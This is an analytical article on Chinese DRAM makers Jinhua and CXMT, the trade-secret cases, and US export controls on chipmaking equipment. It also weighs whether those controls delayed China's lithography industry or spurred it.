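Unlike Sinovel, which could load stolen software onto turbines it already had, a company that copies a memory chip needs a factory, and a few foreign firms make most of the machines that go in it. In 2016 two Chinese companies, Fujian Jinhua and the firm now called CXMT, set out to make DRAM, the main working memory of computers and phones. Prosecutors later linked Jinhua to technology taken from a foreign rival, Micron, and CXMT to technology taken from another, Samsung. In 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from American equipment, but CXMT could keep buying foreign machines. By 2026 CXMT was the fourth-largest DRAM maker in the world and Jinhua was a minor one.

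DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and an 8-gigabit chip has more than eight billion of them. Chips of one type, such as DDR4, follow a published standard, so a computer can use chips from any maker. A new company therefore needs, more than a new product, a process recipe that makes billions of capacitors almost exactly alike and cheaply enough to sell the chips. Few companies have managed this. In 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States still had a combined share of about 92% of DRAM sales, according to figures in 证券时报's *正式量产，直线拉涨，A股超级龙头突发利好* (2026).

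### Micron's files at UMC

In May 2016, state-owned Jinhua signed an agreement to get its DRAM process from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. According to Huxiu's *福建晋华与长鑫* (2026), Jinhua would pay for the factory and equipment, UMC would develop a 32-nanometre process, and the two would share the results. (Companies name their processes by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number usually means more memory on each silicon wafer.) But UMC made logic chips to other companies' designs and had no DRAM business of its own.

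UMC hired people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* summarises what UMC later admitted. UMC made one recruit, Stephen Chen, a senior vice president and had him lead negotiations with Jinhua. Chen then hired J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential Micron information with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron's files on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so staff could keep using the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set how small and how close together the parts of a chip can be.

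When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua that same month and took charge of its factory.

Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in the United States in December 2017. The two companies responded by suing Micron in China over patents, and in July 2018 a Chinese court ordered Micron's subsidiaries there to stop selling some of their products.

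### What the Entity List decision removed

By the autumn of 2018, less than three years after its founding, Jinhua was close to large-scale production. It had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, enough for millions of chips, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Its deadline for starting full production, some 60,000 wafers a month, was only months away.

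On 30 October 2018 the U.S. Department of Commerce put Jinhua on the Entity List, which bars anyone from shipping controlled American goods to listed organisations without a licence. The department said in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) that Jinhua was close to completing substantial DRAM capacity, probably using American technology. It argued that the new supply threatened the long-term survival of American companies that made essential parts for military systems. This argument was largely economic, and a Washington trade lawyer quoted in DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* called the move unprecedented.

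The licence requirement covered software and technical help as well as machines and parts, and officials would refuse applications by default. Jinhua had bought most of its equipment from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement, and the other two companies recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Huxiu adds that the suppliers stopped answering calls and emails, and that IBM, whose software helped run the factory, broke off contact the same day.

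The loss of the engineers affected Jinhua immediately because they had been installing machines on the factory floor and training Jinhua's staff to use them. Jinhua had built its whole schedule around suppliers being there every day.

On 31 October UMC suspended its research for Jinhua. A UMC spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had sent a small number of people to Jinhua's factory, but Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the Financial Times, puts the number at roughly 300 engineers, more than 200 of whom had gone home. The larger number fits better with Jinhua's plan to draw up to a third of its staff from Taiwan. According to the same article, Jinhua was expected to stop production by March 2019, when it would run out of imported materials.

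Jinhua looked for machines in Japan and South Korea, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA kept supplying it, but neither was enough to restart the project. In 2019 the research firm TrendForce described the plant as partly idle, in I-Connect007's *China Embarks Once Again on the Road to DRAM Developmental Independence*.

### A guilty plea, a settlement and an acquittal

A federal grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang in September 2018. UMC settled first. In October 2020 it pleaded guilty to a single charge, receipt and possession of a stolen trade secret, accepted a $60 million fine and promised to help prosecute Jinhua. UMC (2020) emphasized that in return the Justice Department dropped the original charges against the company, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

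Micron and Jinhua announced a global settlement at the end of 2023 and dismissed all their lawsuits against each other. The criminal case against Jinhua still went to trial, without a jury. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted the company of conspiracy and economic espionage. She ruled orally, and the one-page written order does not include her reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that she concluded prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data.

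UMC's plea and Jinhua's acquittal are compatible. UMC admitted that it possessed a Micron trade secret and that an employee used it in the DRAM project. Prosecutors did not prove that Jinhua committed a crime by taking part in that project.

The Entity List requires a much lower standard of proof. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), a committee of government departments needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. An acquittal alone does not take a company off the list, though Han's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* describes Jinhua as having recently emerged from US sanctions. The restrictions had already been in force for more than five years when the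 verdict came.

### What Jinhua makes now

Jinhua is making DRAM again. *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis* (2025), by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, identifies an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip that Jinhua manufactured on a 25-nanometre process. TechInsights' second analysis, *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025), calls it the first generation of Jinhua's 20-nanometre family. The 25-nanometre process is more advanced than the 32-nanometre one that UMC promised in 2016, but DDR4 is an old standard, and the large manufacturers have since made several generations of its successor, DDR5.

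According to a post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on an internet forum about the Chinese military, Jinhua has begun mass production of 19-nanometre DRAM with yields as good as the industry's mainstream. The post reads like a company announcement. Jinhua may have a newer process than the one TechInsights examined, but the 25-nanometre chip is the only one that an independent laboratory is known to have measured, so it is safer to describe Jinhua as selling 25-nanometre DRAM.

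Jinhua's output is even less certain. Huxiu gives a stable 40,000 wafers a month, rising to 60,000 during 2026, without citing a source. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* summarises a forecast by Citrini Research, which lists no capacity for Jinhua in 2026 and expects equipment for the first 60,000 wafers to arrive by the end of the year. Jinhua's chips were on the market in 2025, so its output cannot be zero. But a factory already making 40,000 wafers a month should not still be waiting for its first big delivery of machines, so the true figure is probably below Huxiu's.

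Citrini also reports that the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua and two other companies. If CXMT does so, Jinhua, which once expected to get DRAM technology from UMC, will get it from a Chinese rival instead.

### The alleged leak from Samsung to CXMT

In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors brought indictments over a leak of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. They allege that a former Samsung employee copied out about 600 process steps by hand, and that CXMT put former Samsung staff in charge of development. An indictment gives only the prosecutors' side, and the allegations against Jinhua failed in court, so these should be treated with the same caution.

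If the account is accurate, CXMT got much more useful help than UMC did. The Micron file that Wang used helped set the dimensions of a chip, while a list of 600 steps is close to a whole process recipe. The people who allegedly ran the work at CXMT had seen a similar recipe in use, so they could tell which settings mattered and recognise faults they had met before. Copying by hand also leaves no file for an IT department to find.

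Even so, a recipe of that length is hard to follow well enough to make money. Suppose that each step leaves a fraction p of the chips unharmed and that faults in different steps are unrelated. After n steps, the share of chips that still work is

yield = pⁿ

With 600 steps, small differences in p have enormous effects:

| Chips unharmed by each step | Chips that work after 600 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
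| 99.9% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 94% |

A factory that gets each step 99% right makes almost no chips it can sell. Knowing the right furnace temperature helps, but reaching 99.9% takes good machines, months of adjustment and many ruined wafers. A company that has the recipe but can't get its machines serviced will probably stay in the first row of the table.

CXMT also got some technology legally. At the end of 2019 it licensed and bought DRAM patents from the Canadian patent company WiLAN that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker. CXMT was about to start mass production by then, so the patents were probably more useful as protection from lawsuits than as a source of knowledge about making chips. Jinhua had no such protection when Micron sued it.

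### CXMT's technology and sales in 2026

TrendForce expected CXMT, then called Innotron, to begin mass production of an 8-gigabit chip by the end of 2019. The company has since gone through several generations of DRAM. Choe (2025), an analyst at TechInsights, gives the areas of three of its chips, which show how much more memory it learned to fit on a wafer. The process names come from TechPowerUp and from Li, in *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development*.

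| CXMT generation | Process (nm) | Chip capacity (gigabits) | Chip area (mm²) | Gigabits per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 | 8 | 79.20 | 0.10 |
| Third | 17 | 8 | 44.66 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 16 | 16 | 66.99 | 0.24 |

The fourth generation holds about 2.4 times as much memory per square millimetre as the first. CXMT used it to make its first DDR5 chips, which TechInsights found in retail memory modules. TechInsights judged at the time that CXMT was about three years behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

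On 20 September 2026 CXMT announced that its fifth-generation process had entered mass production. The company warned investors that it had no large-scale sales from the new process yet and that the yield would take time to rise. It says it is also mass-producing LPDDR6, the newest type of memory for phones. An official quoted by The Investor suspected that volumes and yields might be lower than CXMT's announcement suggested.

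CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from below 1% in 2023 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). It fell to 9% in the third quarter, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%.

CXMT lost about 9 billion yuan in 2024 and made its first annual profit in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it earned 77.6 billion yuan on revenue of 150.3 billion. Third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times the figure a year before.

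Most of that jump came from the price of memory. AI data centres had bought so much DRAM that it was scarce everywhere, and the industry's revenue rose to 4.7 times its level of a year earlier, although it shipped only about 4% more memory. If CXMT had only kept pace with the market, it would have taken in about 78 billion yuan in the quarter instead of 119 billion. The difference of about 41 billion reflects what CXMT did better than its competitors. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited new capacity and a faster start-up of its factories as well as prices, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

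### How much the equipment cutoff explains

Until October 2018 Jinhua was, if anything, ahead of CXMT. It had a pilot line and an established partner, while CXMT was more than a year from mass production. A year later Jinhua's plant was partly idle and CXMT was about to start selling chips. Both companies started in the same year and had the same government and home market. The Entity List decision almost certainly caused Jinhua's stoppage, because nothing else that happened to the company that autumn could have emptied its factory within days.

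It is harder to say whether the lack of machines caused Jinhua's failure, because the ban took away its equipment suppliers and its technology partner, UMC, in the same week. UMC blamed the ban for its withdrawal, but it was also facing criminal charges over the project and might have left anyway. If it had left without a ban, Jinhua would have had a well-equipped factory but nobody to finish developing the manufacturing process. CXMT was less exposed because it had recruited its own development team, partly from abroad, and didn't depend on a single partner for its process technology.

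CXMT's later experience helps separate the effects of the two losses, because it faced equipment controls but kept its engineers. National restrictions on chipmaking tools now limit what it can buy, and TechPowerUp reports that they set back its more advanced processes by years. CXMT still began making DDR5 and kept expanding. It already had working factories, and the restrictions covered certain machines rather than everything American. Washington also considered putting CXMT on the Entity List but had not done so as of August 2026. Counterpoint Research still warns that new trade restrictions could disrupt CXMT's equipment purchases, and Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30 percent DRAM memory market share by 2030* treats access to tools as the main limit on its plans.

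The cutoff explains much less of the difference in size. CXMT's three factories can process about 300,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026). If Jinhua really processes 40,000, the gap is 260,000. Jinhua's site has room for 120,000, so filling it on schedule would have closed less than a third of the gap. Jinhua might have built more factories, but so would any company with CXMT's money and support. The gap in memory produced is wider than the gap in wafers because CXMT's newer processes fit more memory onto each wafer.

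Jinhua might have struggled even with full access to tools. CXMT had that access in its early years, but it still held less than 1% of the market in 2023 and had another heavy loss in 2024. If Jinhua had been left alone, it would probably have been small and losing money for most of the years it stood idle. It mainly missed out on practice. CXMT worked through four generations of chips in those years and was ready when prices rose, while Jinhua was still on its first generation when it came back.

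Huxiu puts the interruption at nearly six years, which fits the other dates. Jinhua was making trial chips in 2018, was expected to run out of materials in early 2019, and was selling DDR4 again by 2025 at the latest. It had planned to reach full volume, 60,000 wafers a month, at about the start of 2019. Even on Huxiu's optimistic figures, it would get there in 2026, more than seven years late, and Citrini does not expect it before 2027.

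## Whether denied inputs delay a rival or spur its own industry, 1987–2026

Jinhua lost nearly six years after its American suppliers withdrew in 2018. But a refusal to sell also gives the refused country a reason to build the missing machine itself. The same export control can hold a country back for years and still bring forward the day when it no longer needs to buy, though people often argue as if only one of these effects could be real.

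Say that a government refuses to sell a machine in year R, and that the refused country has its own working substitute in year S. If the sale had gone through, the country might still have built such a machine one day, in year U. Then

delay = S − R

spur = U − S

Suppose a country is refused a machine in 2019, builds a substitute in 2037, and would otherwise have built its own in 2050. The refusal leaves it without the machine for 18 years but gives it a domestic one 13 years sooner. The dates of the refusal and the substitute are usually on record, but the date the country would otherwise have built its own never is, so any estimate of the time gained is partly a guess. The refusal can even delay the domestic machine, if engineers who never get to use the foreign one learn more slowly.

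### A supercomputer, a rocket engine and a processor

In 1987 India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer. The United States feared that India would use it for weapons research and offered a less powerful model for weather forecasting. The next year the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. The centre produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its designers linked many small processors, called transputers, which they could buy from the British company Inmos, rather than trying to copy Cray's very fast processor. But programmers had to divide each calculation among the transputers, and some calculations are hard to divide.

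India had a much harder time building a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. These give more thrust per kilogram than other common fuels but stay liquid only at about −253°C and −183°C, respectively. In 1991 India ordered two such engines, and the know-how to make them, from Russia's space agency, Glavkosmos. The United States objected that the deal would spread missile technology, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies. In 1993 Russia cancelled the transfer of know-how but agreed to sell finished engine stages, which India flew from 2001. India's own engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014.

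In the third case, which looks like the best evidence for a spur, China had begun developing its own processors years before the US cut off supply. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying more processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China and was almost three times as fast on the standard test. Little more than a year is too short to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it. Chinese engineers had been working on this family of processors for about a decade, and an earlier one had powered a supercomputer in 2011. Tianhe-2 itself did not get Chinese replacements for the Intel parts until about 2018. TaihuLight was also weak at moving data, and it scored below Tianhe-2 on a second test that depends on this ability.

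| Input refused | Year of refusal | Substitute | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray supercomputer, to India | 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | 4 |
| Know-how for a cryogenic engine, to India | 1993 | Successful flight, 2014 | 21 |
| Intel processors, to China | 2015 | TaihuLight, 2016 | 1 |
| The same processors, in Tianhe-2 itself | 2015 | Chinese processors, about 2018 | 3 |

India replaced the Cray quickly by designing around the missing processor with parts that nobody withheld, and China replaced Intel's processors quickly because it had started long before the ban. India's rocket engineers had neither advantage, since they needed that kind of engine and had little experience with it. They also learned more slowly, because a computer designer can test a change within hours, while a rocket agency may wait years for its next flight and lose a satellite if the engine fails. Being able to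 buy finished Russian stages probably also made the work somewhat less urgent.

Chipmaking machines share features with both kinds of case. China already had companies that made some of them, but in lithography it was almost as far behind as India had been with its engine.

### What a lithography machine has to do

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is roughly

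line width = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. An *immersion* DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. An EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33. If k is 0.3, the immersion machine can print lines about 43 nanometres wide and the EUV machine lines about 12 nanometres wide.

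Names like "7-nanometre" stopped matching any measurement long ago, and the finest lines on such a chip are about 20 nanometres wide. An immersion machine can produce them by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, which is called *multipatterning*. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine processes a quarter as many wafers for that layer, and the extra exposures add errors. A chipmaker without EUV therefore needs more machines to make the same number of chips and discards a larger share of them.

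The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines. In 2024 it also had 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

### The controls of 2019, 2022 and 2024

In 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to China. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a Chinese customer (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

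The rules of October 2022 went much further. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the United States barred exports to all of China of machines useful only for making advanced chips. It barred a much longer list of machines, useful for both old and new chips, only from factories that make advanced chips and from certain named companies. American suppliers could knowingly sell almost nothing to an advanced Chinese factory. Japan and the Netherlands adopted narrower controls of their own in 2023.

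In December 2024 the United States added more types of chipmaking machine to its export controls, some of them chosen to make multipatterning harder, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also claimed authority over any foreign chipmaking machine that contains even one chip made with American equipment, which could cover every such machine in the world. It exempted companies exporting from countries with equivalent controls, and exports from 33 listed countries, which included Japan and most of the European Union but not South Korea, Taiwan or Malaysia.

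CoCom had needed every member's consent. Washington could now threaten to act alone, but in practice it still left much to its allies. Officials told CSIS that the new rules covered immersion machines from ASML's NXT:2000i upwards, so a Chinese factory could still buy the slightly older NXT:1980Di with Dutch permission. That model can make 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning.

In August 2025, the United States ended another exception to its export controls, which had let a few foreign companies with factories in China import American equipment without licences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), these companies would get licences to keep their existing factories running but not to expand or upgrade them.

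### How Chinese chipmakers kept buying

Leaving less advanced machines uncontrolled mainly led to a Chinese buying spree. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024, China spent $38 billion on products and services from the big foreign toolmakers. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) puts China's stock of modern ASML lithography machines in the hundreds.

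SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, including AI accelerators. These chips are China's best-known chipmaking success, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes them to ASML machines that China bought before the restrictions took effect, not to any Chinese advance in lithography.

Rules based on the buyer's identity are also easy to get around. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American suppliers. Other buyers may simply have said that their machines were for older chips. American officials can't easily check, because they need Chinese permission for an inspection, may wait months for it, and go in under escort. The House committee also describes a Huali Microelectronics factory that was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line while not on the Entity List.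 By the time governments agree that such a factory is advanced, it may have all the machines it needs.

Some suppliers also looked for a way around the rules. Washington told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain equipment to SMIC, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied Materials then began building machines for SMIC in the United States, finishing and testing them in South Korea, and shipping them from there as foreign goods. It reasoned that the hours of work in Korea changed the machines' country of origin. The Commerce Department disagreed, because nearly all the parts had come from the United States. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the case covered 56 shipments worth about $126 million. The February 2026 penalty was twice that sum, the legal maximum,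 but by then SMIC had had the machines for years.

Machines in China also need repairs and spare parts. According to a Financial Times report that the committee cites, Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from other firms' engineers, well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban such servicing in advanced factories and extend the controls on the most important machines to every buyer in China.

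### Etching and deposition

Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs machines that deposit thin films on the wafer, etch patterns into them and clean the surface. Chinese companies have made the most progress in these machines. American companies supplied about half of YMTC's factory equipment before the United States restricted its purchases in 2022. YMTC is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

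The home market is large enough to support these toolmakers. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chip factory equipment in China to grow from about $44 billion in 2026 to almost $61 billion in 2028. James (2026) writes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition. KLA is a weak benchmark for these tools because it mainly sells machines that inspect and measure chips. The House committee still places Chinese suppliers behind the foreign leaders in most equipment for the most advanced chips, though it has a reason to stress what China cannot do.

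China's progress is very uneven even outside lithography. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive film, or *photoresist*, that China uses with DUV machines, and they have barely started on photoresist for EUV. Most of the rest is imported, largely from Japan, so even a factory that used only Chinese machines would have to stop production if those imports ended.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

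China had been trying to build its own lithography machines long before anyone restricted their sale. In 2002 the government founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or SMEE, for this purpose. It sold one simple type of DUV machine in the early 2010s, earned about $50 million from it, and dropped it for lack of interest. SMEE built a prototype of a better model in 2011 and has hardly sold any. Chipmakers could buy from ASML, whose machines were faster and ruined fewer wafers, so they had no reason to help SMEE find the faults in its machines. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its factory.

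In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun producing immersion DUV machines (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Two state-owned shareholders founded the little-known company in 2023 with 7 billion yuan. It took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked firm whose prototype SMIC had been testing since 2025. Its first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

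The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

| Year | Chinese immersion machines | ASML immersion machines | Chinese output as a share of ASML's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 5 | 130 | 4% |
| 2027 | About 20 | About 169, if output grows with capacity | 12% |

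Even these percentages make the Chinese machines look better than they are. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Some important parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from suppliers have held down output in 2026. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a factory needs machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early models cannot demonstrate. A buyer may need months to approve a machine for use on a production line.

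For SMIC, the machines may matter more as insurance. If Western governments stopped all sales and servicing, it would at least have an alternative.

### An EUV prototype and a 15-watt lamp

China's secret EUV project is modern chipmaking's closest parallel to the Soviet copying of the American atomic bomb, and people involved have compared it to the Manhattan Project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine nearly fills a factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

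The team relied heavily on ASML's technology. It includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Reuters' sources thought the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machine components while a camera above each desk films them. The project has salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. It also uses export-restricted Japanese parts.

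Most of all, it lacks good mirrors. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine has to steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss takes months to make each set, and the subsidiary that makes them works only for ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. An engineer who leaves ASML can take a good understanding of how the mirrors fit into the machine, but probably not the ability to polish them. The mirrors are a chokepoint in the narrow sense that they have one supplier and no quick replacement.

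The other great difficulty is producing the light. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024, showed a light source that works on a similar principle. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces just over 15 watts and that 90% of its components are Chinese. ASML was using 250-watt sources by 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). It has since demonstrated 1,000 watts, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

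Power matters because each wafer needs a certain dose of light. If exposure took up all of a machine's time, one that handled 100 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source would handle six with a 15-watt source. According to published figures, Langdao's source gets its 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser. At the same efficiency, it would need a laser of almost 17,000 watts to reach 250, and the collecting mirror would have to survive far more heat and tin. The company has run its source for 100 hours, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, lists both power and long-term stability as major problems.

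Langdao expects to sell the technology, a light source rather than a complete machine, in three to five years. Jo (2026) interviewed Korean specialists for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and they doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China was publicising such prototypes partly to persuade other countries that their controls were pointless.

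### Forecasts and the July announcement

The AI Futures Project tried to forecast when Chinese lithography machines would be in large-scale commercial use, rather than when the first ones would work. Its two milestones were producing 7-nanometre chips with Chinese immersion machines and producing 5-nanometre chips with Chinese EUV machines. It assumed, as a starting point, that China would take as long as ASML and its customers had.

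It first matched China's best machine to an old ASML model. The forecasters judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nanometres, and its customer TSMC took 11 years to start commercial production with such machines. Adding these intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. It also measured how long the whole industry took to get from its first efforts to commercial production, and added that time to the dates when China began.

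| Milestone | From matching machines | From the industry's history |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre chips with Chinese DUV machines | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| 5-nanometre chips with Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

News of the first immersion machines a few weeks later did little to undermine this forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com presented it as an embarrassment. The forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and they expected its machine to be about as good as one ASML introduced in 2009. If Aishengna's machine is that good, it has arrived a year early, and the same calculation gives 2032 to 2035, a shift of one year. If it is worse, the forecast moves less or not at all.

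The bank UBS sounds more optimistic about DUV, but its forecast and AI Futures Project's may not disagree much. According to TrendForce, UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, though it thinks EUV is unlikely within ten. UBS was forecasting the production of machines, while AI Futures Project was forecasting the production of 7-nanometre chips with them. UBS compares China's present ability with ASML's in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML needed another 11 years to build one capable of 7 nanometres.

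A forecast based on one company's history could easily be wrong. Demand partly set ASML's pace. Nobody needed a 7-nanometre machine in 2009, so a country in a hurry might do in five years what ASML did in eight. China also knows which approaches failed, such as ASML's use of xenon before it settled on tin, and AI may speed up the software and simulation work. But ASML had world-class suppliers from the start and perfected its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Chinese toolmakers have to work with less experienced suppliers and chipmakers, who may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step has ruined a wafer. The early 2030s seem quite possible for DUV, but EUV at commercial scale by then would require almost everything to go right.

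### What company data can measure

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors, estimates the effects of US export controls on American suppliers. It uses records of which American companies supplied which Chinese customers, and compares companies whose customers came under the controls with similar companies whose customers did not. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and did not make up for the lost business with new customers elsewhere. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell.

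These costs fall on the country that imposes the controls. They matter to the argument that controls spur a rival's industry, because American toolmakers fund research from their sales, but they are weak evidence about Chinese sales, research spending or patents.

A similar comparison of Chinese companies has to deal with an awkward problem. The usual method, *difference in differences*, takes the change at companies under controls and subtracts the change at companies free of them:

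estimated effect = change at restricted firms − change at unrestricted firms

In a hypothetical case, a restricted chipmaker and an unrestricted Chinese toolmaker each file 100 patents a year, and both would have risen to 110 without controls. With controls, the chipmaker falls to 90 and starts buying from the toolmaker, whose filings rise to 130 as a result. Subtracting the toolmaker's change from the chipmaker's gives −10 − 30, or a loss of 40 patents, because the method counts the toolmaker's gain from the controls as further loss to the chipmaker. Compared with the 110 patents each would have filed without controls, the chipmaker loses 20, the toolmaker gains 20, and the country loses none.

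Comparing the restricted firms with firms that do no business with them would help, but few Chinese chip firms are that isolated. Governments also target firms that are large, ambitious or close to the military, and these would have developed differently even without restrictions. Patent counts are weak evidence of whether a machine works. UBS treats a surge in Chinese lithography patents as a sign of progress, and it may be one, but SMEE has filed EUV patents while struggling to sell a much simpler machine.

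### The case for delay

Controls on EUV have been the strictest and longest-lasting, and after more than seven years China still has no substitute. Reuters' sources inside the Chinese effort, who had little reason to overstate the success of US policy, said that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips.

SMIC's record gives a rough idea of the delay so far. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, and SMIC was making such chips by 2022, about four years later. TSMC began 5-nanometre production, with EUV machines, in 2020, so SMIC would have followed in 2024 if it had stayed four years behind. AI Futures Project writes that SMIC has been attempting 5-nanometre chips without EUV but has not reached a viable yield. The delay beyond the original four-year gap is therefore at least two years and still growing, while TSMC has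 moved on to 2 nanometres. SMIC might have fallen further behind even with EUV machines, since 5-nanometre chips are also harder to make in other ways.

The House committee adds that the later controls failed because they were looser, leaving most factories in China free to buy less advanced machines, which Chinese chipmakers then stockpiled. The sales figures confirm the stockpiling, but they don't show that a complete ban would have worked as well for etching machines as it did for EUV. China already had companies that could make etching machines.

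### The case for spur

The history of SMEE is the best argument that denying inputs spurs a rival's own industry. China had ambition, state money and a national lithography company from 2002, but got very little in return for about 20 years because its chipmakers preferred ASML's machines. Export controls gave those chipmakers a reason to test Chinese machines and report their faults, which subsidies had not done. The timing also fits. China began its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. Huawei turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in 2020, and its affiliate SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, dates from 2021.

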